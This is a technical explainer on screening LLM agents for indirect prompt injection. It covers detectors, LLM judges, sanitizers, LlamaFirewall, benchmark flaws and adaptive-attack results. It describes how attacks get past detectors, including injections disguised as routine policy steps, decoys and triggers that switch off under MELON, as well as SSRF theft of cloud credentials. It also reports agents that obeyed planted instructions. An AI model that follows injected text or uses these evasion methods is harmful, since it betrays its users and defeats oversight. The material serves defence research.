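Munirathinam tried to catch paraphrases with sequence alignment, which biologists use to find related stretches of DNA or protein. His detector compares the text with 187 known attack phrases. A matching word adds 3 points, a listed synonym adds 2, and an unrelated or extra word subtracts 1. A paraphrase that replaces all four words of an attack phrase with listed synonyms scores 8, compared with 12 for an exact match. If the detector divides the first score by the second, the result is 0.67, which is above its threshold of 0.6. Adding one filler word in the middle would then lower the result to 0.58, and the detector would miss the paraphrase.

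On a set of 60 attacks, mostly paraphrased, alignment raised the number caught from 1 to 14. It also raised false alarms on 339 harmless sentences from 3 to 13.

### Small fine-tuned classifiers

A classifier learns from labelled examples instead of fixed phrases. Most of those in common use build on DeBERTa, a compact language model from Microsoft that reads text but does not generate any. The model converts the input into a list of numbers, and a final layer turns these into two values, z_b for benign and z_m for malicious. The score is

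s = e^(z_m) / (e^(z_b) + e^(z_m))

and lies between 0 and 1. The layer flags the text if s reaches a threshold, usually 0.5 by default. If z_b is 0 and z_m is 2, for example, the score is 0.88. The default threshold would flag this text, and a stricter one of 0.95 would let it through.

Meta released Prompt Guard 2 in April 2025 in two sizes, 86M and 22M, named for their millions of parameters (not counting the large table that represents the vocabulary). According to Meta's model card, *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M*, the larger version takes 92.4 milliseconds to classify 512 tokens on an A100 graphics processor, and the smaller one takes 19.3. The larger model would take about 3.6 seconds to scan a page split into 39 pieces one after another, so Meta recommends scanning the pieces in parallel.

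The model card for Prompt Guard 2 defines "malicious" narrowly, as an explicit attempt to override earlier instructions. The first Prompt Guard also had a label for injections in general, which Meta dropped as too broad to be useful. Prompt Guard 2 may therefore miss an injection that reads like a routine business request. In August 2026, Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* documentation still presented it as the version to use.

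The security company Protect AI released its first prompt-injection classifier in 2023 and version 2 in 2024. *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) reports that version 2 flagged a harmless question about ignoring a warning in some code, because the word "ignore" dominated its decision. Li and Liu built their own classifier, now called PIGuard, to correct this kind of bias.

Li and Liu first trained their detector in the usual way, then fed it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so each one the detector flagged revealed a bias. They had an LLM write 1,000 harmless sentences containing the flagged tokens, added these to the training data and retrained the detector from scratch. Its accuracy rose from 64.3% to 87.3% on harmless sentences full of typical attack words, and from about 76% to 77% on real attacks.

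Operators can also fine-tune a classifier on their own data. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) raised PIGuard's F1 score from 0.52 to 0.94 by training it for one pass on a collection that included injections with delayed triggers. The test items came from the same collection, so the gain on unfamiliar attacks would probably be smaller. Liu similarly found that detectors do best on text formatted like their training data.

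### An LLM as judge

Whether a sentence is an injection often depends on the task. "Forward this invoice to accounts" is harmless if an employee asked the assistant to carry out the requests in an email, but suspicious if they asked for a price comparison. Most small classifiers receive only the text being screened, but an LLM judge can also receive the user's request.

*AgentWatcher* (2026) gives its judge a list of rules, the user's task, the untrusted text and the agent's response. One rule covers text that takes control away from the original task, and another covers requests for extra actions. The judge reasons about the case, then answers "no", or answers "yes" and gives the injected passage. The check needs the agent's response, so it runs after the model has read the tool result, but it can still run before the next tool call.

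An operator who wants a score instead of a verdict can calculate one from the judge's output probabilities. Liu asked a model a yes-or-no question and divided the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". The operator can then set a threshold on the score, as with a classifier.

Judges are slower and cost more. In Li and Liu's 2024 test, GPT-4o averaged 7.9 seconds per input and PIGuard averaged 15 milliseconds. Current models may well be faster, but the time and cost of calling a large LLM for every result still add up over a long task. The judge also reads the attacker's text, so an injection can target it. It should therefore have no tools, so that an attacker who fools it can cause only a wrong verdict.

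### Rewriting the result

An LLM can return a version of the result without the suspect text, instead of accepting or rejecting the whole result. The purchasing assistant would then still get a supplier's prices from a page with a hidden instruction. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2026) notes that this cleaning can take a lot of computation and can damage the meaning of the text. The rewriting model may also change a number, or follow the injection and write it into the cleaned version.

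A layer can limit these risks by having the LLM only mark the passages to remove and having ordinary code delete them, so the result contains only text from the original. For structured tasks, the LLM can instead fill in a fixed form with fields such as part number, price and delivery time. Code can check that the price is a number, so that field cannot hold an instruction. A free-text field such as "supplier's notes" would still need screening.

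### Hidden test tasks and repeated runs

Another approach, known-answer detection, tests whether a tool result diverts a model. The layer gives a separate LLM a small task with a secret answer, such as repeating a random code, and places the tool result after it. If the LLM doesn't return the code, something in the result has probably diverted it; otherwise, the result probably contains no injection. DataSentinel (2025) fine-tunes this LLM against a simulated attacker to make it easy to divert, so that even an injection written to preserve the secret answer is likely to stop the LLM from returning it.

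MELON, also from 2025, runs the agent's next step a second time with the user's request replaced by a neutral task. Because their goals differ, the two runs should normally produce different tool calls. If both produce the same call, the instruction for it probably came from the tool results, and MELON raises an alarm. (Munirathinam's summary of MELON reverses this rule.) The second run roughly doubles the computation. MELON also misses injections that change only the agent's written answer, and it can raise a false alarm when the user has asked the agent to follow instructions in a document.

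*ActGuard* (2026) looks for the cause of a suspicious action without a full second run. At each step, the agent's model also lists the tools it would plausibly use next. If it then picks a tool that is not on the list, ActGuard searches earlier results for the passage that best explains the choice. If the tool was expected, ActGuard looks for the source of the arguments, because an attacker may change only an argument, such as an address. The model can therefore read complete results and is checked only when it tries to act on them.

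### LlamaFirewall

LlamaFirewall combines several of these methods. Meta released it as open-source software in April 2025 and uses it in its own products. The latest version that piwheels' *llamafirewall*, a package listing, showed in May 2026 was 1.0.3, by then almost a year old. It has four kinds of scanner:

- Prompt Guard 2 scans user messages and tool results.
- AlignmentCheck, which Chennabasappa and colleagues describe as experimental, uses an LLM to compare the agent's actions with the user's request.
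- CodeShield checks code that the agent writes for security flaws.
- Custom scanners apply an operator's own regular expressions or LLM prompts.

Chennabasappa and colleagues illustrate the design with an agent that plans a beach holiday. An attacker has hidden an instruction on a travel review site to summarise the user's chat history and send it to an outside server. The defence has two chances to stop this:

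1. Prompt Guard 2 scans the page when the agent downloads it. If it flags the page, LlamaFirewall drops the page from the context.
2. If Prompt Guard 2 misses the instruction, the agent may start to summarise the chat history. AlignmentCheck should recognise that this does not help to plan a holiday and stop the agent before it sends the request.

If both scanners fail, nothing in this scenario inspects the request. In the purchasing assistant, the outgoing scanner and the URL allowlist would inspect it.

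AlignmentCheck receives the user's goal, the agent's earlier steps and its newly chosen action. It does not receive raw tool results, which makes it harder for an attacker's text to reach it, though the agent's reasoning can still repeat that text. It is instructed to accept the action when in doubt. In one published example, a user asked an agent to visit two people's websites. AlignmentCheck approved a visit to the first site in 0.9 seconds and flagged a visit to an unrelated address in 1.5 seconds. It might also flag a purchasing assistant for visiting new suppliers' sites found through a search, since the employee never named those sites.

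Chennabasappa and colleagues tested the scanners on recorded runs of ten models in AgentDojo:

| Scanners | Attack success rate | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 47.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 7.5% | 47.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | 2.9% | 43.1% |
| Both | 1.8% | 42.7% |

Together the scanners stopped about nine in ten attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but also about one in ten ordinary tasks that the agents would otherwise have completed. AlignmentCheck accounts for most of both effects. Protection also depends on the threshold. At the setting in the table, Prompt Guard 2 reduced successful attacks by 57%. According to the model card, it prevented 81.2% of attacks in AgentDojo at a threshold that reduced utility by 3%.

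These figures come from one type of attack, which used an openly worded "important" instruction of the kind that Prompt Guard 2 is built to detect. The models were old, including GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. The runs were recordings, so the agents could not react to a blocked result. An attack counted as stopped if a scanner raised an alarm at any point, even after the harmful action.

AlignmentCheck running on Llama 4 Maverick detected over 83% of attacks, with a false positive rate of 2.5%, on Meta's own benchmark of 300 harmless and 300 malicious scenarios. Much smaller models would save compute, but they raised more false alarms.

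### The tool-result boundary gate

Several research groups independently built similar screening layers in 2026. Munirathinam counts four between April and July, among them Zhao and colleagues' ClawGuard, and proposes a common name, the "tool-result boundary gate". He claims credit for the name and not for the invention. A gate does three things:

1. It intercepts the raw result before the program adds it to the context.
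2. It runs a set of different detectors and assigns any finding to a family of attacks, such as data exfiltration or instruction override.
3. It applies a policy for that family or that tool, which blocks the result, flags it with a note or quotes it as data.

Operators write policy rules in terms of attack families, so the rules don't depend on a particular detector. For example, the rule "block any exfiltration attempt in a web page, but only flag one in a file from our own server" still works after someone replaces the classifier. The gate sits outside the model, so it needs no retraining, and the operator can audit its decisions separately.

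Blocking a tool's result doesn't undo what the tool has already done, such as a malicious server deleting a file while answering a request. The operator also has to choose what happens when a scanner crashes or times out. The scanners in *COPEX* (Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents that use MCP, let the content through in that case. This is reasonable for an experiment, but a real system should withhold the result, because an attacker could try to crash the scanner on purpose.

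### False alarms and base rates

Because injections are rare, the purchasing assistant's detector raised about 100 false alarms and only nine true ones over 10,000 pages. In general,

precision = r × p / (r × p + f × (1 − p))

where r is the recall, f is the false positive rate and p is the share of results that carry an injection. In the example, r is 0.9, f is 0.01 and p is 0.001, which gives about 8%. For half of the alarms to be true, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09%.

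One false alarm can stop a whole task, so false alarms can affect a larger share of tasks than of single results. If f is the false positive rate for a single result, the chance of at least one false alarm among n harmless results is 1 − (1 − f)^n. With 20 results, that chance is about 18% when f is 1% and just under 2% when f is 0.09%. The same formula applies to a page that the layer splits into pieces, so operators should measure the false positive rate on whole results instead of single pieces.

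The formula assumes that false alarms are independent, which they often aren't. Liu found that PIGuard gave its maximum score of 1.00 to a banking tool's short confirmation that a password had changed. An agent with this detector would fail every time a user changed a password, while other tasks might never trigger an alarm. Testing the detector before launch on results from each of the agent's tools would reveal such cases.

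One remedy is to run a fast classifier on every tool result and send only the flagged ones to an LLM judge. In the example above, the judge would read about 109 results instead of 10,000. If it cleared 95 of the 100 false alarms and confirmed eight of the nine real injections, precision would rise to about 62%. The judge can't recover injections the classifier missed, so the classifier's threshold should be fairly low.

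Another remedy is a list of exceptions. In September 2026, Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes* announced a preview of a feature that lets customers of its commercial screening service list words, phrases and regular expressions that cause false alarms. Exceptions should be narrow, since an attacker who learns of one could try to use it to get injected instructions past the screening.

### Responding to a flag

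| Response | What the model receives | Cost to the task |
|---|---|---|
| Drop | A short error in place of the result | Loses everything in the result, including what the task needs |
| Clean | The result without the suspect passage | Adds time and may remove or change useful text |
| Label | The full result with a warning | Very little, but the model may still obey the injection |
| Stop | Nothing further | Loses the whole task |
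| Ask the user | Whatever the user approves | Interrupts the user and teaches them to click through false alarms |

Dropping a suspicious result works well when the agent can use other sources. A purchasing assistant that loses one supplier's page can still compare the other suppliers, as long as it tells the employee which one is missing. The error message should not repeat the suspect text, because that would put the injection back into the context. If a mailbox search returns 50 emails and one is suspicious, the screening layer should drop only that email.

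Attackers can also abuse this response. A dishonest supplier could post an obvious injection in a customer review on a rival's page, so that the assistant drops the page and leaves the rival out of the comparison. Cleaning would prevent this if the detector can locate the planted passage.

Labelling works only if the model follows the warning, and role labels are unreliable for the same reason. It is therefore best for low scores or for agents that can't do much harm. Stopping makes sense when the score is high and the agent has access to money or secrets. Before asking a user, the layer should show the suspect passage and the action it would lead to, because a general warning gives the user no basis for a decision.

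The layer can also let the model read a flagged result but restrict what the agent may do afterwards. For the rest of the task, the purchasing assistant could still write its table of suppliers but would need approval to search the mailbox or visit a new address. A false alarm then causes little disruption if the remaining work is harmless.

### Screening tool descriptions

Screening tool results leaves tool descriptions unchecked. A poisoned description can affect even tasks that never use the tool, because the model reads all the descriptions each time it chooses a tool. The screening layer should also scan each tool's whole definition, including the names, descriptions and default values of its parameters.

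Birhan and colleagues' context scanner uses an LLM to check each tool definition when a server registers the tool and each result before it enters the context. The LLM answers "allow" or "block". The scanner removes a blocked tool from the agent's list, and the task continues without it. However, the scanner does not recheck definitions that change later, so a server could register a harmless tool and rewrite its description after approval. A defender can close this gap by storing a hash of each approved definition and disabling the tool whenever the hash changes, until someone has reviewed the new version.

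Tool descriptions are also harder to judge than results. A result such as a price list rarely needs to contain instructions for the model, but a tool description consists of them, so a detector can't treat every instruction as suspicious. In Birhan and colleagues' tests, which ran each scenario only once, the scanner barely lowered the average success rate of attacks that used descriptions to alter a user's parameters, from 55% to 50%.

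More useful warning signs in a tool's description are mentions of other tools, requests for data unrelated to the tool's purpose, and instructions to hide something from the user. A weather tool, for example, doesn't need the contents of a password file. An agent's tools change far less often than the pages it reads, so a person can usually read every description before approving it.

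## How well does injection screening hold up against attack?

Screening stops most attacks from published collections, but attackers who can test their text against a detector usually get past it. The measured success rate therefore depends at least as much on the attacker as on the detector. In October 2025, one group of researchers reported that their screening method let no attacks through on a standard benchmark, but that their own stronger attacks got past it in 30% of cases.

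### Tests with fixed attacks

Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, tested two controls, both of them LLMs that edit what crosses the tool boundary:

- The Minimizer removes unnecessary data from outgoing calls, judging by the user's request and the tool's description.
- The Sanitizer rewrites incoming results to leave out anything that looks like an injected instruction. It also receives the user's request.

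Their main test used AgentDojo, which simulates a bank account, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and an office with email and files. AgentDojo pairs ordinary user tasks with injections hidden in the data the agent reads, giving 949 test cases. Every case used the same openly worded "important" instruction that Meta used to test LlamaFirewall. The agent ran on GPT-4o. Utility under attack is the share of user tasks the agent completed with an injection present.

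| Defence | Attack success rate | Benign utility | Utility under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.69% | 83.02% | 50.01% |
| Standard detector | 7.95% | 41.49% | 21.14% |
| Minimizer | 18.15% | 70.01% | 50.03% |
| Sanitizer | 0% | 74.09% | 69.15% |
| Minimizer and Sanitizer | 0% | 58.41% | 58.59% |

The standard detector, a classifier that comes with AgentDojo, stopped most attacks but halved the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed. Repeating the user's request after each tool result stopped fewer attacks (27.82% still succeeded) but did not reduce task completion.

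The Minimizer helped mainly against data theft, because stolen data is usually data that the task doesn't need. It protects less against harmful actions that require no extra data, such as deleting a file. It also removed arguments that the tools required. In the purchasing assistant, for example, it might remove the delivery address from a request for a shipping quote. Adding it to the Sanitizer lowered benign utility by about 16 percentage points and stopped no more attacks, because the Sanitizer had already stopped them all. The Minimizer might still be useful against attacks that get past the Sanitizer.

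The Sanitizer's own effect on benign utility is less certain. Utility fell by about nine points, but it also varied by more than five points between runs. Bhagwatkar and colleagues examined nine tasks that failed repeatedly with the Sanitizer in place. In seven, the Sanitizer had kept the necessary information and the agent made a mistake of its own. In the other two, the Sanitizer had deleted something the agent needed. Bhagwatkar and colleagues also report no false positives, but they evidently did not count these two tasks. The Sanitizer writes out each result again, so the system produced 2.67 times as many output tokens as it did without a defence.

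They then ran the Sanitizer on three more benchmarks. In Agent Security Bench (ASB), agents split a task in two and choose tools for each half. InjecAgent replays prepared tool results that contain injections. Tau-bench simulates customer-service conversations, and the researchers added attacks that steal data.

| Benchmark | Defence | Attack success rate | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASB | None | 68.75% | 72.83% |
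| ASB | Sanitizer | 16.33% | 64.25% |
| InjecAgent | None | 8.30% | not measured |
| InjecAgent | Standard detector | 3.10% | not measured |
| InjecAgent | Sanitizer | 0.30% | not measured |
| Tau-bench | None | 56.09% | 51.73% |
| Tau-bench | Standard detector | 0% | 6.90% |
| Tau-bench | Sanitizer | 0% | 59.09% |

On tau-bench, the standard detector stopped every attack but also almost all useful work. If each task involved ten tool results and a single false alarm made the task fail, a false positive rate of about 18% would explain the whole loss. Liu measured a similar rate for PIGuard on simulated tool results.

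Bhagwatkar and colleagues claim perfect security on all four benchmarks, but 16.33% of attacks on ASB still succeeded. They explain that many of ASB's "attack tools" do nothing harmful, so there is no reason for the Sanitizer to remove their output, yet ASB counts every use of one as a successful attack.

### Faults in the benchmarks

Bhagwatkar and colleagues found several faults in ASB, including this scoring rule. ASB also adds the attacker's tool to the agent's selection, even when the agent didn't choose it. When the researchers let the agent choose from all the tools, including the attacker's, the success rate without any defence fell from 73.58% to 9.25%, so the test's design had accounted for about seven in eight of the successful attacks.

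ASB measures utility badly too. Its tools return the same answer whatever the arguments, and it checks only whether the agent called the right tools. An agent can get full marks by calling every available tool, as Llama 70B did, or by calling the right tools in the wrong order, such as transferring money before checking the balance.

AgentDojo has smaller problems. Some of its injections overwrite information that the user's task depends on, such as the amounts on a bill, so the agent can't finish the task even if it ignores the attack. Some of its checks are too strict. In one task the agent must send a summary to a colleague, and it fails if it sends the right summary but also sends that colleague an extra message. Correcting these faults raised GPT-4o's utility under attack, with no defence, from 60.87% to 72.19%. Older studies that used AgentDojo may therefore have counted failures caused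 by the benchmark as effects of the attacks.

InjecAgent does not measure utility, so a filter that deleted every tool result would get a perfect score. Bhagwatkar and colleagues advise against using InjecAgent or ASB in future security tests and have released a corrected version of AgentDojo.

A more basic fault is that all these attacks are fixed and easy to recognise. A detector that blocks them may have learned to recognise only this set.

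### A three-stage attack

To test the Sanitizer harder, Bhagwatkar and colleagues built an attack with three stages and moved to the next stage only when the previous one had failed:

1. The first stage uses one of AgentDojo's existing attacks.
2. The second stage uses seven templates that disguise the instruction as harmless, trustworthy information about the data. Some add an obvious injection as a decoy, so that a detector may remove the decoy and leave the real instruction.
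3. In the third stage, an LLM that knows how the defence works rewrites the injection up to ten times, using feedback from the defence and examples of earlier successes and failures.

They compared the Sanitizer with PromptArmor, a published method in which an LLM identifies the injected passage and ordinary code then finds and deletes it. (The method is unrelated to the security firm PromptArmor, which demonstrated the attack on Google's Antigravity.) The test used only the Slack part of AgentDojo.

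| Defence | Stage 1 | Added by stage 2 | Added by stage 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor method | 8.0% | 64.0% | 3.5% | 75.5% |
| Sanitizer | 0% | 12.5% | 17.5% | 30.0% |

Most of the decline in PromptArmor's protection came from the disguised instructions in stage 2, which required no knowledge of the defence. Bhagwatkar and colleagues attribute the difference between PromptArmor and the Sanitizer to the Sanitizer's rewriting of the whole result. A rewrite may drop irrelevant text without recognising it as an attack, whereas a system that only deletes what it has identified keeps everything it missed. This counts against having an LLM only mark passages for deletion, but that design protects the accuracy of prices and other data, so an operator may have to choose between the risk of missed attacks and the risk of altered data. The two methods also used different prompts, so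 it is unclear from the test how much of the gap came from the rewriting.

The 30% figure is probably too low for a determined attacker, because the people who built the defence also built the attack and used only ten rewrites.

### Attacks adapted to the detector

In the same month, a separate team including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind tried to break 12 published defences (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second*). Most of these defences had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero. The team assumed that the attacker knows the defence's design and has plenty of computing power, which is the usual assumption in computer security.

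All their automated attacks repeat four steps. A program proposes candidate texts, scores how well each one works against the defended system, selects the best, and uses them to propose new ones. In the attacks on detectors, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote eight candidates at a time. The program placed each one in the simulated environment, ran the agent, and recorded what the agent did, whether the detector raised an alarm, and how confident the detector was. A second LLM rated each attempt from 1 to 10, because a pass or fail would not show which failed attempts had nearly succeeded. The search could make up to 800 queries per test case.

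Nasr and colleagues ran this search on 80 cases from AgentDojo. The table compares the search with AgentDojo's fixed attack and gives the benign utility of each combination.

| Detector | Gemini 2.5 Pro: fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro: adaptive attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro: benign utility | GPT-5 Mini: adaptive attack | GPT-5 Mini: benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74.23% | 75% | 72.16% |
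| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 39.18% | 81% | 42.27% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 26% | 94% | 72.16% | 75% | 77.32% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 58.76% | 56% | 60.82% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39.18% | 49% | 53.61% |

With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent, the adaptive attack got past three detectors in at least 90% of cases and past PIGuard in 71%, but PIGuard also cut benign utility almost in half. Prompt Guard 2 preserved most or all of the agent's utility but gave little or no protection. Even the fixed attack succeeded in 26% of cases with it and 30% without it, a much smaller reduction than Meta had measured with the same kind of attack on other models.

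The choice of model mattered more than some of the detectors. The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, with or without a detector. The adaptive attack succeeded less often against GPT-5 Mini with no detector than against Gemini 2.5 Pro with Protect AI, Prompt Guard 2 or Model Armor.

Detectors slowed the search for a successful attack. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median number of queries before the first success was 13 without a detector and between 21 and 46 with one. The extra queries are an obstacle if each one risks discovery, but they matter less when the attacker can download the same detector, as with Prompt Guard 2, and privately discard every text it flags.

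Many of the successful texts presented the harmful action as a routine step that company policy required before the user's task could go ahead. They contained no order to ignore anything and no obviously hostile wording. A detector that flagged them would also flag many ordinary workplace messages. Combining several detectors did not solve the problem either.

Defences that depend on a hidden test also failed. Against DataSentinel, the attacker's text redefined the task without stopping the separate LLM from repeating its secret code. The main model then did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as an undefended model. Against MELON, with a Llama 3.3 70B agent, the attacker succeeded in 76% of cases without knowing about the defence. After learning how MELON works, the attacker added a condition that switched the injection off in the second run, where the agent only summarises,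 which raised the success rate to 95%.

Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote injections for simulated tasks, watched how the agent responded and tried again, without knowing whether a defence was active. Participants and the automated search both attempted 29 of the same scenarios. At least one participant succeeded in every one, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the participants, because hundreds of them could try each scenario and the search had only one run. The best individual who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%.

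Developers now run adaptive attacks on their own products. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an LLM that the company trained by reinforcement learning to attack its browser agent. Before settling on an injection, the attacking model can test a draft in a simulator, which returns a full record of how the browser agent would act and reason, including the reasoning that an outside attacker can't see.

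In one attack it found, a user asked for an out-of-office reply, and a planted email led the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. Other attacks took the agent through tens or hundreds of steps. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent to resist such attacks and released it to all Atlas users. The company still thinks prompt injection, like online fraud, will probably never be fully solved.

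### Attacks that a scanner can't observe

Even a perfect detector covers only the text it receives. Birhan and colleagues built COPEX, their October 2026 benchmark, to separate attacks that a model can resist from those that happen outside its context. They kept the agent software fixed and changed only the model. The benchmark has 25 types of attack with five variants each, and they ran every variant three times on each of nine models, for a total of 3,375 trials.

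Attacks succeeded in 64.4% of trials on average, from 44.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 81.6% for Grok 4.3. The average includes attacks that no model could have stopped, such as those on faulty client software, which always worked. The type of attack closest to a poisoned web page hides instructions in a file that the agent reads. It never succeeded against Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1, but always did against GPT-5.5, GPT-5 Mini and Grok 4.3. Each model had only 15 trials of this attack, and an LLM judged them, so the results are a poor guide to how the models would rank on other injections.

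For the screening test, Birhan and colleagues used eight attack types and four models, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the scanner:

| What the scanner reads | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 80.6% |
| The user's request | 50.6% |
| Tool definitions and results | 53.8% |
| Both | 41.2% |

Their headline result is the fall from 80.6% to 41.2%, but part of it comes from scanning the user's request. If the user is honest, as with the purchasing assistant, scanning the request should find nothing, so the fall to 53.8% is the better guide. Nearly all of that improvement came from three of the eight attack types:

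- Attacks that used tool descriptions that did not match what the tools did fell from 85% to zero.
- Attacks in which a server changed its set of tools after the start of a session fell from 85% to 15%.
- Attacks that tricked the agent into revealing its internal list of tools fell from 95% to 35%.

The other five types changed little or not at all. When a server used a name that resembled a trusted server's, scanning its definitions and results didn't help, probably because the text looked legitimate. An operator can prevent that attack more reliably by connecting only to servers on an approved list.

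An attack called MCP rebinding succeeded in every trial, with or without scanning. It changes the network address behind a server's name, so the client connects somewhere else. A text scanner can't stop this because the text in the model's context stays the same, but a control that checks network connections could.

These figures are rough because each variant ran only once per model in the screening test. Birhan and colleagues measured only attack success, so the figures also don't show how often the scanners would interrupt harmless work.

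### Current models with and without screening

Anthropic publishes some of the most detailed figures for recent models in the system cards that accompany its releases. It screens tool results with detectors it calls probes and reports attack success with the probes on and off. The tests in its September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 used Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan. Gray Swan trained Shade on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then gave it 200 attempts at each of those scenarios against newer ones.

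Claude Opus 5 looked very secure against the first version of Shade, which succeeded in 2.68% of attempts without probes and 0.39% with them. Gray Swan then made a stronger version by training it for longer and on more varied attacks. The table shows the stronger version's results against models with extended thinking turned on.

| Model | Successful attempts without probes | Successful attempts with probes | Scenarios breached with probes |
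|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.87% | 34.09% | 39 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.93% | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 15.76% | 35 of 40 |

The probes stopped about four in five of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded against Opus 5. The attacker still breached every scenario, because it could keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 18.21% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 87% of the time. Operators who rely on probes should also limit how often the same source can try, for example by blocking a website after its first flagged page.

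Anthropic considers this test harsher than real conditions, since a real attacker rarely knows the exact task and risks discovery with every attempt. But the test may be too mild in one respect, because Gray Swan did not retrain the attacker against the newest models, and the card does not describe training it against the probes.

The results for Fable 5.1 also show a conflict between two safety measures. When another classifier detects a possible cybersecurity risk, it passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. This happened to about 64% of requests in the stronger test. All the successful attacks came through the older model, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. This comparison may make Fable 5.1 look more resistant than it is, because the classifier had already diverted the requests that looked most dangerous.

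Screening had no measurable effect when the agent worked through a graphical interface. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 0.07% of attempts both with and without probes, too few for any difference to appear. Older models had much more room for improvement. VentureBeat reports that on a similar kind of task, attackers given up to 200 attempts breached Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

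For browser agents, the improvement was much larger. Anthropic's July 2026 system card reports that attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.08% with them. In the September test, safeguards reduced the rate for Fable 5.1 from 2.64% to zero across 110 scenarios. These safeguards combine the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous outgoing calls, so the figures don't show how much the screening of results contributed. The September test also reused attacks that had worked on an older model, without adapting them further to the safeguards.

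The quality of the screening also matters. In an earlier browser test, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each environment. The attacker succeeded in 8.0% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 alone, 7.6% with the company's old safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. None of these comparisons includes how many ordinary tasks the safeguards interrupted, so they cover only the security side of the trade-off.

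Figures for other companies' models usually don't separate the model from its screening. In the July results from Gray Swan's benchmark, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts in 16.5% of cases for Meta's Muse Spark and 43.9% for GPT-5.6 Luna, a less robust relative of GPT-5.6 Sol. Gray Swan tested these models through their public services, which may include screening. It also changes the benchmark over time. After it added new scenarios and attacks, the rate for Opus 5 rose from 2.0% in July to 4.8% in September, although the September test also allowed some requests to go to the older model.

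### Detecting a lie without context

OpenAI argued in March 2026 that better detectors can't fully solve prompt injection. It criticised "AI firewalling", in which a system between the agent and the outside world classifies inputs as attacks or ordinary content. It said these systems usually miss fully developed attacks because recognising one is as hard as recognising a lie, and the system often lacks the information it needs to do so.

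The company's example of a false email about a restructuring illustrates the difficulty. The email claimed that the assistant had permission to send an employee's details to a compliance system. To recognise the deception, a detector would need information that is not in the email, namely whether that system exists and whether anyone had given permission.

The Sanitizer may have done better than detectors that read only the tool result partly because it also receives the user's request. But the more freedom a user gives the agent, the less the request helps to distinguish an injection from part of the task. In OpenAI's example, the user had asked the agent to research the day's emails and check every source about the process for new employees, and the injected instruction to look up an employee's details fits that request quite well.

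There is still a good case for using detectors. Nasr and colleagues broke every detector they tested, but they consider detectors useful, within limits, because they are easy to install and can block unsophisticated attacks. For example, someone who plants the same hidden text on hundreds of websites can't adapt it to each company's defences. Anthropic's coding results also show that screening can stop most attempts by a much stronger attacker. The tau-bench result suggests that the benefit disappears if false alarms ruin ordinary tasks.

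OpenAI recommends designing the system so that a successful deception does little damage. It compares the agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds and will sometimes believe customers who lie. The employer therefore doesn't rely on the worker's judgement alone. Its payment software caps the refund any customer can receive, which limits the loss even when the worker is completely fooled.

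The purchasing assistant needs a similar limit on its fetch tool. A detector may be unable to determine whether a supplier's page makes a false claim about a "compliance check", but ordinary code can detect that the address given on the page is not on the company's list.

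## How does URL validation keep an agent out of internal systems?

URL validation is ordinary code that lets an agent's fetch tool connect only to permitted destinations. It guards against server-side request forgery (SSRF), in which an injected address makes the tool's server contact an internal machine that the attacker can't reach directly. The hard part is determining which machine an address leads to.

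### How an injected address reaches an internal machine

If a supplier's page tricks the purchasing assistant into fetching an internal administration page, that page enters the context, and a second injected instruction can then make the agent send it out. OWASP's *A10:2021* (2021), an entry in its separate list for web applications, warns that SSRF works even behind a firewall or VPN. Programs on the server itself are also exposed, because many servers run local services that require no login from the same machine (OWASP, 2024).

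Anyone who can write text that an agent reads can supply it with a URL, whereas in an older web application an attacker had to submit the URL directly, for example in a form. *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026), a working draft with no official standing, therefore tells MCP servers to treat every tool-call argument as untrusted.

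In a cloud account, the most valuable target is often the metadata service, a small web service at 169.254.169.254 where software on a virtual machine can look up the machine's settings. Microsoft states that only software on the virtual machine can reach the service and that the traffic never leaves the physical host. The service also hands out temporary credentials. AWS's *Get the full benefits of IMDSv2 and disable IMDSv1* explains that this saves developers from storing permanent ones on the machine. Frichette writes that on AWS, one request returns the name of the machine's role (its set of permissions) and a second returns credentials for that role. An attacker who got the purchasing assistant to make both requests could use the company's cloud account with all the permissions of that role.

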